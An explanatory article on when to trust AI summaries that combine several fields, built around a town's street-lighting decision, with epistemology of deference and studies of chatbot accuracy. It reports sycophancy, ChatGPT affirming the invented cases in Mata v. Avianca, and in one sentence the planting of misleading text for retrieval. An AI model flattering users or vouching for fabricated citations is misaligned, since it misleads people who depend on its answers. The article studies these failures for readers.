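# Depending on AI summaries: how to calibrate trust in systems that synthesise knowledge across fields

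## What does it mean to depend on an AI summary?

An AI summary is a text that an artificial intelligence system produces by condensing other texts. In everyday use, the term covers two different products. One is a summary in the strict sense, a shorter version of something the reader already has, such as a long report pasted in with a request for the main points. The other is an AI synthesis, which answers an open question with a single account that combines material from several sources or fields, most of which the reader has never seen. Both come from systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which run on large language models that learn to produce text by training on huge collections of it.

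Philosophers study dependence on AI summaries because it raises the old question of when a person may believe what she cannot check. Psychologists and computer scientists measure how often the summaries are accurate and how people respond to them. A reader can err by accepting an inaccurate summary or by rejecting an accurate one, and there is no general reason to fear the first error more.

The use of AI to get information has spread fast. In a Reuters Institute survey, 38% of respondents had used generative AI for this in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024 (Simon, *AI is becoming an information gateway*, 2026). YouGov questioned 18,921 people in nine countries for the survey in August and September 2026 (ECO, *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias*, 2026), though comparisons with earlier years cover only six of those countries. Many people also see AI answers without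 going to a chatbot, and 57% of respondents had seen one in a search engine that week. In the United States, six in ten adults read the AI summaries on search pages, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

### A question about street lights

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to switch off the street lights between midnight and five in the morning. Thousands of French communes reduced or cut their lighting during the energy crisis of 2022, and a growing number of new mayors are restoring it, as The Connexion reports in *Many of France's new mayors pledge to switch streetlights back on*. A resident who wants to speak at the council meeting asks an AI system whether the town should switch off its lights. Within seconds she has a page with a paragraph each on crime, road accidents, wildlife, sleep and the electricity bill. The material comes from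 criminology, road-safety research, ecology, sleep medicine and municipal accounts. The AI system ends by recommending that the town switch off the lights on residential streets after midnight and keep the main junctions lit.

She can check very little of this. She might read, for example, that "research has found no clear link between reduced street lighting and crime". That claim has a respectable basis. Steinbach and colleagues compared recorded crime with the energy-saving lighting strategies of local authorities in England and Wales, including dimming and part-night switch-off, and found no clear relationship for any strategy. The protocol for *Does darkness increase the risk of certain types of crime?* describes the study's weaknesses. Only 62 of 174 authorities supplied data, and those that expected no harm from darker streets may have been more willing to do so. The crime figures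 did not include the hour of the offence, so Steinbach and colleagues could not separate night-time crimes from daytime ones. Instead, they counted the types of crime they thought were more likely after dark, such as burglary and robbery.

*Illuminating Crime Prevention*, a study of street-light upgrades in Washington, DC, reports significantly fewer night-time offences for at least a year, with no evidence that crime moved into adjacent streets. This does not necessarily contradict the findings from England and Wales, because Washington improved its lighting while the English and Welsh authorities reduced theirs, and adding light need not have the opposite effect of removing it. There are few studies of reductions and switch-offs, as the French environmental economist Chloé Beaudet notes in *Analyses socio-économiques des politiques de réduction de la pollution lumineuse* (2026). A resident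 who reads only the summary's one sentence cannot learn from it about the missing authorities, the Washington result or how few studies there are. She would also have to check the other four paragraphs, in fields with their own methods and journals.

### Dependence, trust, reliance and deference

If the resident's only reason for believing that darker streets do not raise crime is that she read it in the answer, she is epistemically dependent on the system. Epistemic dependence means holding a belief because a source holds or asserts it, without having the evidence oneself. It comes in degrees. Had she read the study by Steinbach and colleagues, she would still depend on the police forces that recorded the crimes. Her dependence is not a failing, because nobody has the time or the means to master every subject. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues,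 2026) cites the philosopher John Hardwig for this last point.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a source will be right or helpful. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting what the source supplies or acting on it. The two often go together, but someone can rely on a source without trusting it. The resident may doubt the answer and still read from it at the meeting, because the meeting is tonight and she has nothing better. The Reuters Institute survey suggests that this sort of motive is common. Simon reports that 64% chose a faster and easier answer as a main reason for using AI, while 21% said that they got more reliable information from it than from other sources. Yet 75% of those who had used AI for factual questions trusted the answers. People seem to use AI for convenience and also trust its answers, so it is risky to infer how much someone trusts a system from how often she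 uses it.

Deference is stronger than reliance. A person defers when she gives a source's judgment more weight than her own on some question. If the resident had always thought that dark streets invite burglary, and drops the view after reading the answer, she has deferred. If she uses the answer only as a list of things to consider and weighs them herself, she has relied on it without deferring. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, use the term more broadly, counting it as a form of deference whenever people take a system's claims as inputs into their own reasoning. The narrower sense is more useful for the street-light case because it distinguishes a resident who takes facts from the answer from one who adopts its conclusion over her own.

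Calibrated trust rises and falls with how often the source is right on that kind of question. If the system gets nineteen of twenty questions about energy costs right, but only twelve of twenty about the causes of crime, a resident with calibrated trust would rely on its paragraph about the electricity bill and treat its paragraph about burglary as tentative. The system's own calibration is a separate property, the match between the confidence it states and how often it is right. Even with calibrated trust, a resident who accepts every energy answer will accept a false one about once in twenty times. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance.

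Experiments on advice usually define appropriate reliance in these behavioural terms, saying that people should accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Karnatak and colleagues object that this leaves out why people accept it. One user may accept a correct answer because she has looked at the evidence, and another because the layout and tone of the page encouraged her to, but a count of right and wrong acceptances scores them the same. The difference matters in practice because the second user would probably have accepted a wrong answer in the same layout. The behavioural measure is still useful over many questions if the test includes enough wrong answers that look good, because someone who goes by layout alone will accept them.

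### How a system makes the answer

The resident can see neither the evidence nor how the system turned it into a page of text. That process has roughly five steps, and something can go missing at each.

It starts with training, long before her question. A large language model processes an enormous amount of text, and much of the information in it ends up in the model's parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. Marchal and colleagues call this parametric knowledge. A system without a search function writes its whole answer from this knowledge. The model keeps no record of which document each fact came from, so the answer may come without a source that anyone could look up. It may also be out of date. A model whose training text ended in 2023 could reproduce a good deal about the French switch-offs but nothing about the mayors who are now reversing them. The parameters also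 hold little or nothing about subjects that people have rarely written about, such as the accident record of one town.

Many systems then turn the resident's question into one or more queries, send them to a search engine or a database, and add the text that comes back to the material from which the model writes. This makes up for some of the model's out-of-date knowledge, but the summary then also depends on what the search can reach. Marchal and colleagues note that current models have limited access to information behind proprietary or specialised interfaces, which would include many journal archives and perhaps the council's own accounts. They also warn that outsiders can plant misleading text where such systems will retrieve it. A more ordinary problem is that the search can miss a study without the summary showing that anything is missing.

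The system then selects from the pages that the search returned. The resident's answer on crime could go either way, depending on whether the system gives more weight to the English and Welsh study or the Washington one. According to Marchal and colleagues, it is still largely unclear how current models weigh conflicting sources, and asking the system doesn't settle it, because its account of its own reasoning may be a plausible story produced after the fact. They say the newer "deep research" systems, which run long searches and compare sources before writing, do check findings against one another and backtrack when they conflict.

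The sources a system selects can also answer a different question from the one asked. A search for the savings from darker streets might turn up NRDC's *Are Dark Alleys Really More Dangerous?*, an older magazine piece with figures for Los Angeles. The city expected to save more than $11 million a year in energy and maintenance by converting 215,000 lamps to LEDs, without switching them off. The same passage gives annual consumption as falling from 190 million kilowatt-hours to "110 kilowatt-hours", evidently with a "million" missing. A system might copy the error or correct it, and in either case the resident would not know about it.

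The system also has to compress hundreds of pages into a few hundred words, and qualifications are the easiest thing to cut. The completed article *Does darkness increase the risk of certain types of crime?* discusses a systematic review which found that street-lighting projects reduced crime, but that the reductions tended to appear in daylight as well as after dark. Better visibility can't explain a fall in crime during the day, so something else, perhaps greater pride in the neighbourhood, may have contributed. "Street lighting reduces crime" is a fair short summary of the review, but it is a poor guide for a council thinking about the hours after midnight, because it leaves out the daytime reductions.

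Summaries of health research can have the same problem. Université Paris-Saclay's *Street lighting and light pollution* describes a study in which Pascal Guénel and his colleagues compared 5,222 women with breast cancer to 5,222 healthy women. The results support the hypothesis that artificial light at night raises the risk of breast cancer. However, the researchers estimated each woman's exposure from satellite images of where she lived, and Guénel urges caution because the women exposed to the most light also live with other environmental exposures that are hard to measure. A synthesis may reduce all this to "night-time lighting is linked to breast cancer", which is defensible but omits the caveats the resident most needed. Marchal and colleagues add that current models often blur established fact, inference, opinion and speculation, and a short text leaves little room to restore the distinctions.

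Finally, the system adjusts its answer to the person asking. "Isn't it dangerous to leave our streets dark?" and "How much could we save by switching off the lights?" concern the same policy, but they tend to produce answers with a different emphasis, partly because they bring up different pages in the search. If the system keeps a memory of earlier conversations, it may also consider that the resident works night shifts, or that she once complained about the council's spending. Some of this is useful, since a night-shift worker needs to hear about the walk home at three in the morning. But it distorts the answer when her circumstances or opinions change the system's account of the evidence. Systems tend to agree with their users more than the evidence warrants, which is called sycophancy.

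### How this differs from older sources

People have always depended on sources they could not check, and a patient rarely understands the grounds for a diagnosis. But the patient knows what field the doctor trained in, can find out whether she holds a licence, and would be surprised to get advice from her about street lighting and burglary. The answer the resident received covers all five fields in the same voice, even though the sources may be very different. The wildlife paragraph may rest on a newspaper article such as The Connexion's *French wildlife prospers from darker streets*, the health paragraph on a study of ten thousand women, and the savings paragraph on a city that took a different measure. Karnatak and colleagues point out that people may take fluency and confidence as signs of credibility even where these do not track accuracy. AI systems can also be strong on one task and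 unexpectedly weak on a similar one, so a user may not notice when a question is beyond the system's competence.

Using one voice also hides that the closing advice, which draws on five fields, can be much less reliable than any one of the summary's paragraphs. A resident who consulted five specialists would at least know that she had five opinions to combine. Suppose the advice holds only if all five paragraphs are right, each has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is then 0.9^5, or about 59%. Real cases may differ because errors may cluster and some advice would still hold despite a mistake about hedgehogs.

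An encyclopedia also covers every field in a fairly uniform style, and it condenses as much as any AI system does. But everyone reads the same entry, so a criminologist who finds a mistake in the article on street lighting can have it corrected for all later readers. The resident's answer was written only for her, and her neighbour, who worded the question differently, got a different one. No specialist is likely to see either answer. However, she can ask the system what it left out, which she couldn't do with a printed encyclopedia. Across 45 markets, follow-up questions are the most common use of chatbots among people who turn to them for news, at 42%, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

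An algorithm ranks search results by rules that the reader can't inspect, as with an AI summary, but she can see who published each page, and she compares and condenses the pages herself. An AI answer with links does that work for her. For Karnatak and colleagues, links alone are not enough: a user must be able to tell whether a source supports the particular claim, and why the system picked it. She must also open the source. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of people in 27 markets say they always or often click through to news sources from AI chatbots, against 19% from search engines. But only 9% of those people use chatbots for news, so the 4% is close to half of the actual users, if their own reports are accurate. Those who click through from a chatbot are also more likely than search users to say that they wanted to verify the news or find out more about its source.

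## When is it rational to believe a source you cannot check?

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a belief can be rational even if the person who holds it has no evidence for it. Most later work on trust in experts starts from his argument. He was rejecting a common view in philosophy that a rational belief requires such evidence. On that view, the resident with her page about street lights has almost no rational beliefs on the subject, and it is irrational to believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having read the studies.

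### Good reasons at second hand

Suppose that a researcher has evidence for a claim and a layperson has none. The layperson may still have good reasons to believe that the researcher has good reasons to believe the claim. She may know, for instance, that the researcher has carried out the long inquiry that the question requires. Hardwig argues that it is then rational for her to believe the claim, even if she could not do the research herself, judge the evidence or understand how it supports the claim. His main reason is that denying this leads to an absurd conclusion. Since nobody can master every subject, each new discovery would make everyone without the evidence a little less rational.

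Thinking for oneself is therefore sometimes a mistake. A person can think independently about a few subjects, but if she tried it with everything, she would replace other people's long inquiries with her own brief ones, and her beliefs would be worse. Hardwig says a patient should not read up on his illness and then make his own diagnosis. A layperson may raise objections, but she must let the experts judge whether they are any good. She may refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is protecting colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to her than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument itself.

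Hardwig did not think that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence for the expert's claim. In his view, they show only that the expert knows what he is talking about. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replies that a good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe a claim is itself evidence for that claim. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the debate, reports that recent work has also moved away from Hardwig's narrow notion of evidence. The broader notion is more useful here because it lets a layperson weigh an expert's word against whatever else she knows.

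### Does an AI synthesis preserve the chain?

B may depend on C, who depends on A. Hardwig sets no limit on the length of such a chain, but it must end with someone who has the evidence. A newspaper report of a study can meet this condition, while a rumour that started with nobody in particular does not.

An AI synthesis can meet this condition for a single finding. The resident's sentence about crime may lead back to Steinbach and colleagues, who had the crime records, but she needs a reason to think it does. If the system wrote the sentence without a search, it could have come from the study, a garbled account of it or no research at all. Language models learn from text that people wrote to inform one another, and *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that this text supports a model's claims only if the corrections people made also survive training. The paper predicts that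 training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than who said something, where it came from or what later undermined it. If so, a model could reproduce a well-known finding without its refutation. A search helps because a retrieved page usually has an author whom the resident can look up.

The closing recommendation is a harder case. Hardwig discusses a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, for which some 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. None of them could have done the whole experiment, and many would not know how the team had reached a given number in the article. In his simplified version, one person knows m, another knows n, a third knows that if m is true, so is o, and a fourth knows that n and o together imply p. Nobody has all the evidence for p, yet he thinks we must say either that individuals can know p "vicariously" or that the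 group knows it.

This reasoning does not automatically extend to AI syntheses, even though they also pool what separate people know. In the physics case, a competent person takes every step, including the steps that join the findings together, and the physicists met to argue about the draft. In the resident's answer, criminologists vouch for the finding on crime and ecologists for the one on wildlife. But the model produced the inference that the two together favour dark residential streets and lit junctions, and perhaps no person has ever judged that they do. To believe the recommendation on Hardwig's terms, the resident needs reasons to think that the model combines findings well, and the reputations of the researchers it cites cannot provide those reasons.

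A specialist's review article gives readers who cannot check it more reason for trust than an AI summary does. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that expert authorship is better evidence that a text's view is worth considering than authorship by a language model. He is discussing philosophy papers, but the same applies to a review of street lighting. Readers can tell from the author's name that someone who knows the field thought the parts fitted together.

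### Five kinds of evidence about a source

In later work Hardwig called a layperson's trust in experts at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disputes this. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge, hold that a listener may accept what someone presents as true unless she has stronger reasons not to. Goldman replies that what she learns about the speaker can still make an enormous difference to whether she should believe him. If you sat in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby described the passing traffic, you would probably believe him. You would stop believing him if you opened your eyes and saw that he was wearing a blindfold.

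Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help a novice choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise by people qualified to judge it, their interests and biases, and their track records. The same list applies to an AI system, though each kind of evidence takes a different form.

A novice can rarely judge an expert's arguments directly, because only experts can assess many of the premises. But she can watch how two experts argue with each other. If one answers every objection and the other cannot, the first probably knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give those too. A language model can produce a smooth reply to almost any objection in seconds, whether or not a good reply exists, so its performance in an argument is weak evidence of knowledge. The novice would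 do better to look for premises she can check, such as a claim about her own town.

Agreement between sources doesn't always give us more reason to believe them. Goldman shows that when a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word. Another expert's agreement is evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Two AI systems trained on much the same text may agree for that reason alone.

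Appraisals of a human expert include degrees, licences and the opinions of colleagues. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are published evaluations and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. These scores are harder to interpret than a degree. Karnatak and colleagues cite MetaMedQA, a benchmark that includes medical questions with the correct answer missing from the options. A model with high accuracy on ordinary medical questions did not necessarily notice the omission, but we would expect a doctor who knew the right answer to notice it.

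To show how interests can bias a source, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of those funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest because they are free from social and economic pressure. That seems too generous to commercial chatbots, because the companies that train them have customers to keep. Their bias is also harder to spot than a drug company's, which consistently runs in one direction, because sycophancy varies with the person asking.

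Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. But to check whether an expert was right, the novice seems to need the knowledge she lacks, a puzzle Worsnip also discusses. Goldman replies that answers often become easier to check later. Today it takes an astronomer to work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about engines can see whether the mechanic's repair worked. Once the novice has confirmed some experts this way, they can vouch for others.

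An AI system's record is in one respect easier to establish than a person's, because testers can ask the system thousands of questions with known answers. But the company may replace the model next month, and a good record on energy costs is little evidence that the system is reliable on the causes of crime. Even so, the resident should give a relevant record far more weight than the quality of the system's arguments.

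### How much should a reader defer?

Suppose the resident has good evidence that the system is right more often than she is on some kind of question. She could adopt its answer outright or weigh it against her own view. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, drawing on Joseph Raz's account of authority, argues for adopting it outright. On this view, called preemption, an authority's judgment replaces a person's own reasons for or against a claim.

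The case for preemption is the track-record argument. Suppose the system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the resident gets 60, with independent errors. They will disagree on 42 questions, and the system will be right on 36 of those. If she follows her own view on a third of the disagreements, chosen without any insight into who is right, she loses 12 correct answers and gains 2. She ends with 80 correct answers, but would have had 90 if she had deferred every time.

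An ideal reasoner could perhaps give her own view only the small weight it deserves. But people tend to be overconfident, as Worsnip notes in setting out the argument, so full deference may be their best policy in practice. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* links the current distrust of experts to the ideal of using one's own critical thinking without restriction.

Defenders of the total evidence view, including Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy, hold that an authority's judgment is a weighty reason but does not cancel a person's other reasons. Worsnip thinks Lackey's most forceful objection to preemption is that experts sometimes say obviously absurd things, and a listener who has set aside all her own reasons has no grounds for rejecting them. Lackey also worries that preemption would keep people from reconsidering if their community has taught them to trust a bad authority.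 Jäger and Dormandy object that preemption cuts a person off from her own grounds for belief.

Lange thinks these problems are worse with AI. Because a system is so often right, users may assume its output already reflects their own reasons. The output also gives no sign of doubt when it is wrong. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output has no other reasoning to replace it.

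In the calculation above, the resident did badly because she chose at random which answers to override. If she instead overrode the system on only eight questions where she knew something relevant, and was right on five of them, she would finish with 92. Her own reasons help if she can tell when they are better than the system's, but the track-record argument assumes that she usually cannot.

This assumption is more plausible for some questions than for others. According to Worsnip, preemption is most attractive when the layperson cannot assess the evidence at all, as with raw climate data, or when nearly all experts agree. It is less attractive with a single expert. An AI synthesis is hard to classify because it is one source reporting on many. The experts may well agree, but the resident has only the system's report that they do. If the experts are divided, the philosopher Michael Huemer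 advises suspending judgment, since a layperson is unlikely to settle what they could not.

Questions of value need to be treated separately from questions of fact. Worsnip's example is an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads but has no special expertise in weighing infection against the harm of isolation. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should defer on purely moral questions. The recommendation about street lights involves a value judgment, because it requires weighing the council's savings against a nurse's fear on her walk home. An excellent record on facts gives the resident no reason to defer to the source on that judgment.

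### Lange's four grounds for withholding deference

Lange applies the total evidence view to what he calls artificial epistemic authorities, AI systems in a much better position than the user to know the truth in some field. The user defers to such a system by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference if any of these holds:

- the question lies outside the field for which the system has been validated (domain mismatch)
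- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemption than its name suggests. The user defers unless her own reasons amount to one of the four grounds. That may be a strength, because it discourages the random overriding that made the resident lose ten correct answers. But she has to be able to recognise the grounds.

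The domain-mismatch condition is fairly easy to apply to a system that reads X-rays, because someone has tested it on X-rays. A general-purpose assistant has no such defined domain, so applying the condition strictly would mean that the resident should never defer to one. Lange accepts something close to this, since he thinks few current systems qualify as authorities and narrow medical-imaging tools come nearest. He asks for sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to detect problems, so greater accuracy alone would not qualify a model. For a general assistant, the practical question is therefore how much weight to give its answer.

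Signs of unreliability are often invisible to a lay reader, though she may notice two paragraphs that contradict each other or a figure she happens to know is wrong. Even lawyers missed the signs in *Mata v. Avianca*, a court case that Karnatak and colleagues discuss. Two lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, with plausible names and quotations. One of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were, but this was no test because the answer came from the same system that had invented them. Anyone with access to a legal database, including a layperson, could have exposed the problem by looking the cases up.

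It is easier to notice a conflicting authority than to evaluate one. Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts. Lange's condition does not require this, because the resident only has to notice the conflict and withhold belief. However, she must judge whether the other source is comparably reliable, or she would have to withhold belief whenever a crank disagreed. She may also never learn of the conflict if the synthesis leaves it out.

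A lay reader's main strength is independent evidence. The resident may know, without any training in criminology, that the hospital's late shift ends at two and that the staff walk home along an unlit path. The system probably has no record of this. Lange suggests that users give the system such facts and ask it to reassess. This is useful, though a sycophantic system may change its answer because she seems to want a different one. She must also distinguish facts the system lacks from opinions its answer already takes into account, such as her old belief that darkness invites burglary.

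### Is an AI system an expert, and is its output testimony?

*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) objects to treating AI systems as something like human experts, as the argument so far has done. It argues that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. But if a person successfully makes a system part of her own thinking, the paper argues, the two together can become an expert and an authority. IBME, a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich, says in its announcement of the paper, *New Publication*, that AI itself can hold only weak authority in certain contexts. Boisseau, in *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, also criticises presenting such systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses.

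A radiologist with an imaging tool might qualify as a joint expert of this sort. The resident and her chatbot do not seem to qualify on sleep medicine, since she brings no knowledge of the subject. On this view, the readers who most need help are not consulting an expert.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to Boisseau that the comparison with experts was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. This reply seems sufficient for the resident's purposes. Goldman allows a weak sense of "expert" for someone who knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it, even if she is wrong about the main questions in the field. A good synthesis gives readers much the same knowledge, and its usefulness depends on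 how often it gets the evidence right. Still, human experts recognise unfamiliar cases partly through understanding. If AI systems lack that understanding, that is a reason not to assume that a good track record extends to questions unlike those tested.

The other sceptical argument concerns testimony, which in philosophy means any case of one person telling another something. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that making an assertion requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker, and rejects the view that AI systems make assertions. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) take a middle position. They call chatbots "proto-assertors", a category they draw from the way assertion develops, and reject both the idea that chatbots assert things by proxy and the idea that their assertions are a fiction. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* uses testimony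 as a model for reasoning about AI, without claiming that AI systems testify.

The dispute affects where the burden of proof lies. If AI output is testimony, a reader might claim Burge's entitlement to accept what someone presents as true unless she has stronger reasons not to. If it isn't, she needs evidence of reliability before she accepts anything, as she would with an unfamiliar thermometer. Relying on AI could still be rational in that case. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* makes claims only about what speakers must be able to do and leaves open what justifies a hearer's belief.

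*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already adjust their trust in AI output by subject, difficulty and track record. The paper counts this as treating the output as testimony, though people do the same with instruments. Either way, the resident should look at how the system has done on questions like hers. Burge's principle would also require this, because the known errors of AI systems are reasons not to take an answer at face value.

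### Is accuracy enough?

Karnatak and colleagues argue that accuracy alone does not justify a user in relying on a particular answer from an AI system. They also require epistemic humility, epistemic access and resistance to epistemic injustice. Each must reach a threshold that depends on the context, and a high score on one cannot make up for failure on another. They make no claim about whether AI systems believe or understand anything.

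Humility requires a system to state its limits when the user is deciding whether to rely on it, and to explain what she should do about them. It must also stand by those stated limits when she presses for confirmation, which ChatGPT failed to do in *Mata v. Avianca*. Users may misread signs of a system's limits. AVA-AI, a system for development research, declined to answer 40–70% of the time when its library held about 50 reports, and users took this to mean that it was not very capable. Once the library had grown to more than 4,000 reports, the system declined less than 10% of the time, and a refusal became a useful sign that the evidence was thin.

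Access means the user can inspect, question and contest an answer in practice. Karnatak and colleagues point out that a real legal case cited for something it does not support is harder to catch than an invented one. The reader has to study the ruling to find the mistake, whereas a search may show that an invented case doesn't exist.

A system resists epistemic injustice when it does not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. In 22 scenarios from IatroBench, a medical benchmark, researchers kept the clinical facts the same but presented the question as coming from either a patient or a physician. Across five models, the physician's version received more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral. Every sentence in the patient's answer could be true, so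 a test that only counted false statements would miss the failure.

These cases show that accuracy is not all that matters, but not that all three conditions are always necessary. Suppose the resident knows that independent testers found a system right on 98% of questions about energy costs. She then has good reasons, in Hardwig's sense, to believe its next answer on the subject, even if it gives no sources and admits no limits. If she knew nothing of that record, the system's accuracy would give her no such reason. Humility and access can also help her judge an answer. Unfair treatment of other users would be a serious fault in the system, but it need not make her belief about the electricity bill unreasonable.

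Karnatak and colleagues intend their framework mainly for high-stakes professional work and do not offer a way to score systems against it. Their demands are most convincing where a single error can do serious harm. A patient reducing her medication may know that the system is right 98% of the time, but she cannot tell from that whether the answer she received is among the 2% that are wrong.

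## How often are AI syntheses wrong, and in what ways?

The meaning of a figure like 98% depends on what the testers counted as an error. A synthesis can contain a false claim or one that its cited source does not support, omit a qualification or a finding, or have the wrong emphasis. Most studies measure only one or two of these failures, and news reports tend to call all of them errors.

### Four kinds of failure

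False claims are the easiest errors to recognise. In May 2025, a Finnish broadcaster asked ChatGPT who the pope was, and it named Francis, who had died in April. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of AI answers to news questions by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Microsoft's Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

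An unsupported claim may be true, but its cited source does not back it up. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives an example from the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site, but none of the pages it cited mentioned AXS. The claim could well be right, but a reader could not confirm it by following the links.

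The third failure is omission. In a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) reports that Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the comparison with a placebo, the 26-week period and the finding about body mass index.

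Shifted emphasis is harder to identify, because every sentence may be accurate. Suppose a headphone review praises the sound in one sentence and complains about a broken hinge in the next four. A summary that opens with the sound and ends with a brief mention of the hinge would mislead a shopper, even though nothing in it is false. The resident's answer about street lights could mislead in the same way if it gave the English and Welsh study a full sentence and the Washington study half a clause.

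### Why one score says little about another

In the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's Gemini in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers. The four systems were almost equally accurate, with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. They differed much more on sourcing, which covered both missing sources and sources that did not support the text. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

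AI summaries can become more accurate while their citations get worse. Oumi, an AI company, tested Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times* with SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and the same number in February 2026, after Google had switched the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Landymore's *Analysis Finds That Google’s AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation at a Scale* reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The newer model may have drawn more of its answers from its training and attached pages that were only loosely related.

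A claim can also match its source and still mislead. Xu and colleagues found that 94.8% of the health claims in Google's overviews agreed with the cited pages, the highest rate among the 19 topics. Yet when *The Guardian* showed some health overviews to medical charities and experts, they called several wrong or dangerous. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which a director at Pancreatic Cancer UK said could leave patients too weak for treatment, according to Search Engine Journal. Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the overviews linked to reputable sources.

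These results are compatible. The Guardian's examples do not give an error rate. The 94.8% comes from only 74 overviews and measures agreement with the cited pages, which may be wrong or unsuitable for a particular patient. The method also checks only the claims an overview makes, so it cannot detect missing warnings.

### How often are the claims false?

In Oumi's second test, 9% of answers were wrong, which is among the lower error rates in recent studies. The test used SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have a single correct answer, and Google objected that they do not reflect what people search for. News questions usually need longer answers with many facts, so there is more to get wrong. In the EBU and BBC study, 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem and 45% had a significant problem of some kind. Sourcing problems contributed most to the often-quoted 45%, so it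 is not a rate of false answers.

The rate also varied with the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The systems did badly on fast-moving stories and on questions that required separating fact from opinion. Of 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. When asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave a list of "Key Quotes" in which one quotation was altered and another appeared to be invented.

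The EBU and BBC rates may be somewhat too high. The journalists knew they were rating AI answers, and they were often judging how a system had used their own employer's reporting. Each broadcaster also asked the systems to use its own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. Most importantly, nobody put the broadcasters' own articles through the same checklist, so it is hard to say how much worse the answers were than ordinary journalism.

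The BBC's own answers allow a rough comparison over time. Between December 2024 and the middle of 2025, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The BBC used paid versions of some systems in the first round and free versions in the second, so the real improvement may have been larger. The systems also declined to answer less often, which can push error rates up. The EBU and BBC cite research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which leading chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later.

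Tests from 2026 give a better picture of current systems. For ten weeks from mid-July, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established falsehoods, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report on the results, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Many of their mistakes concerned facts that had recently changed. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Several chatbots quoted an allowance for asylum seekers that the government had replaced in June 2025.

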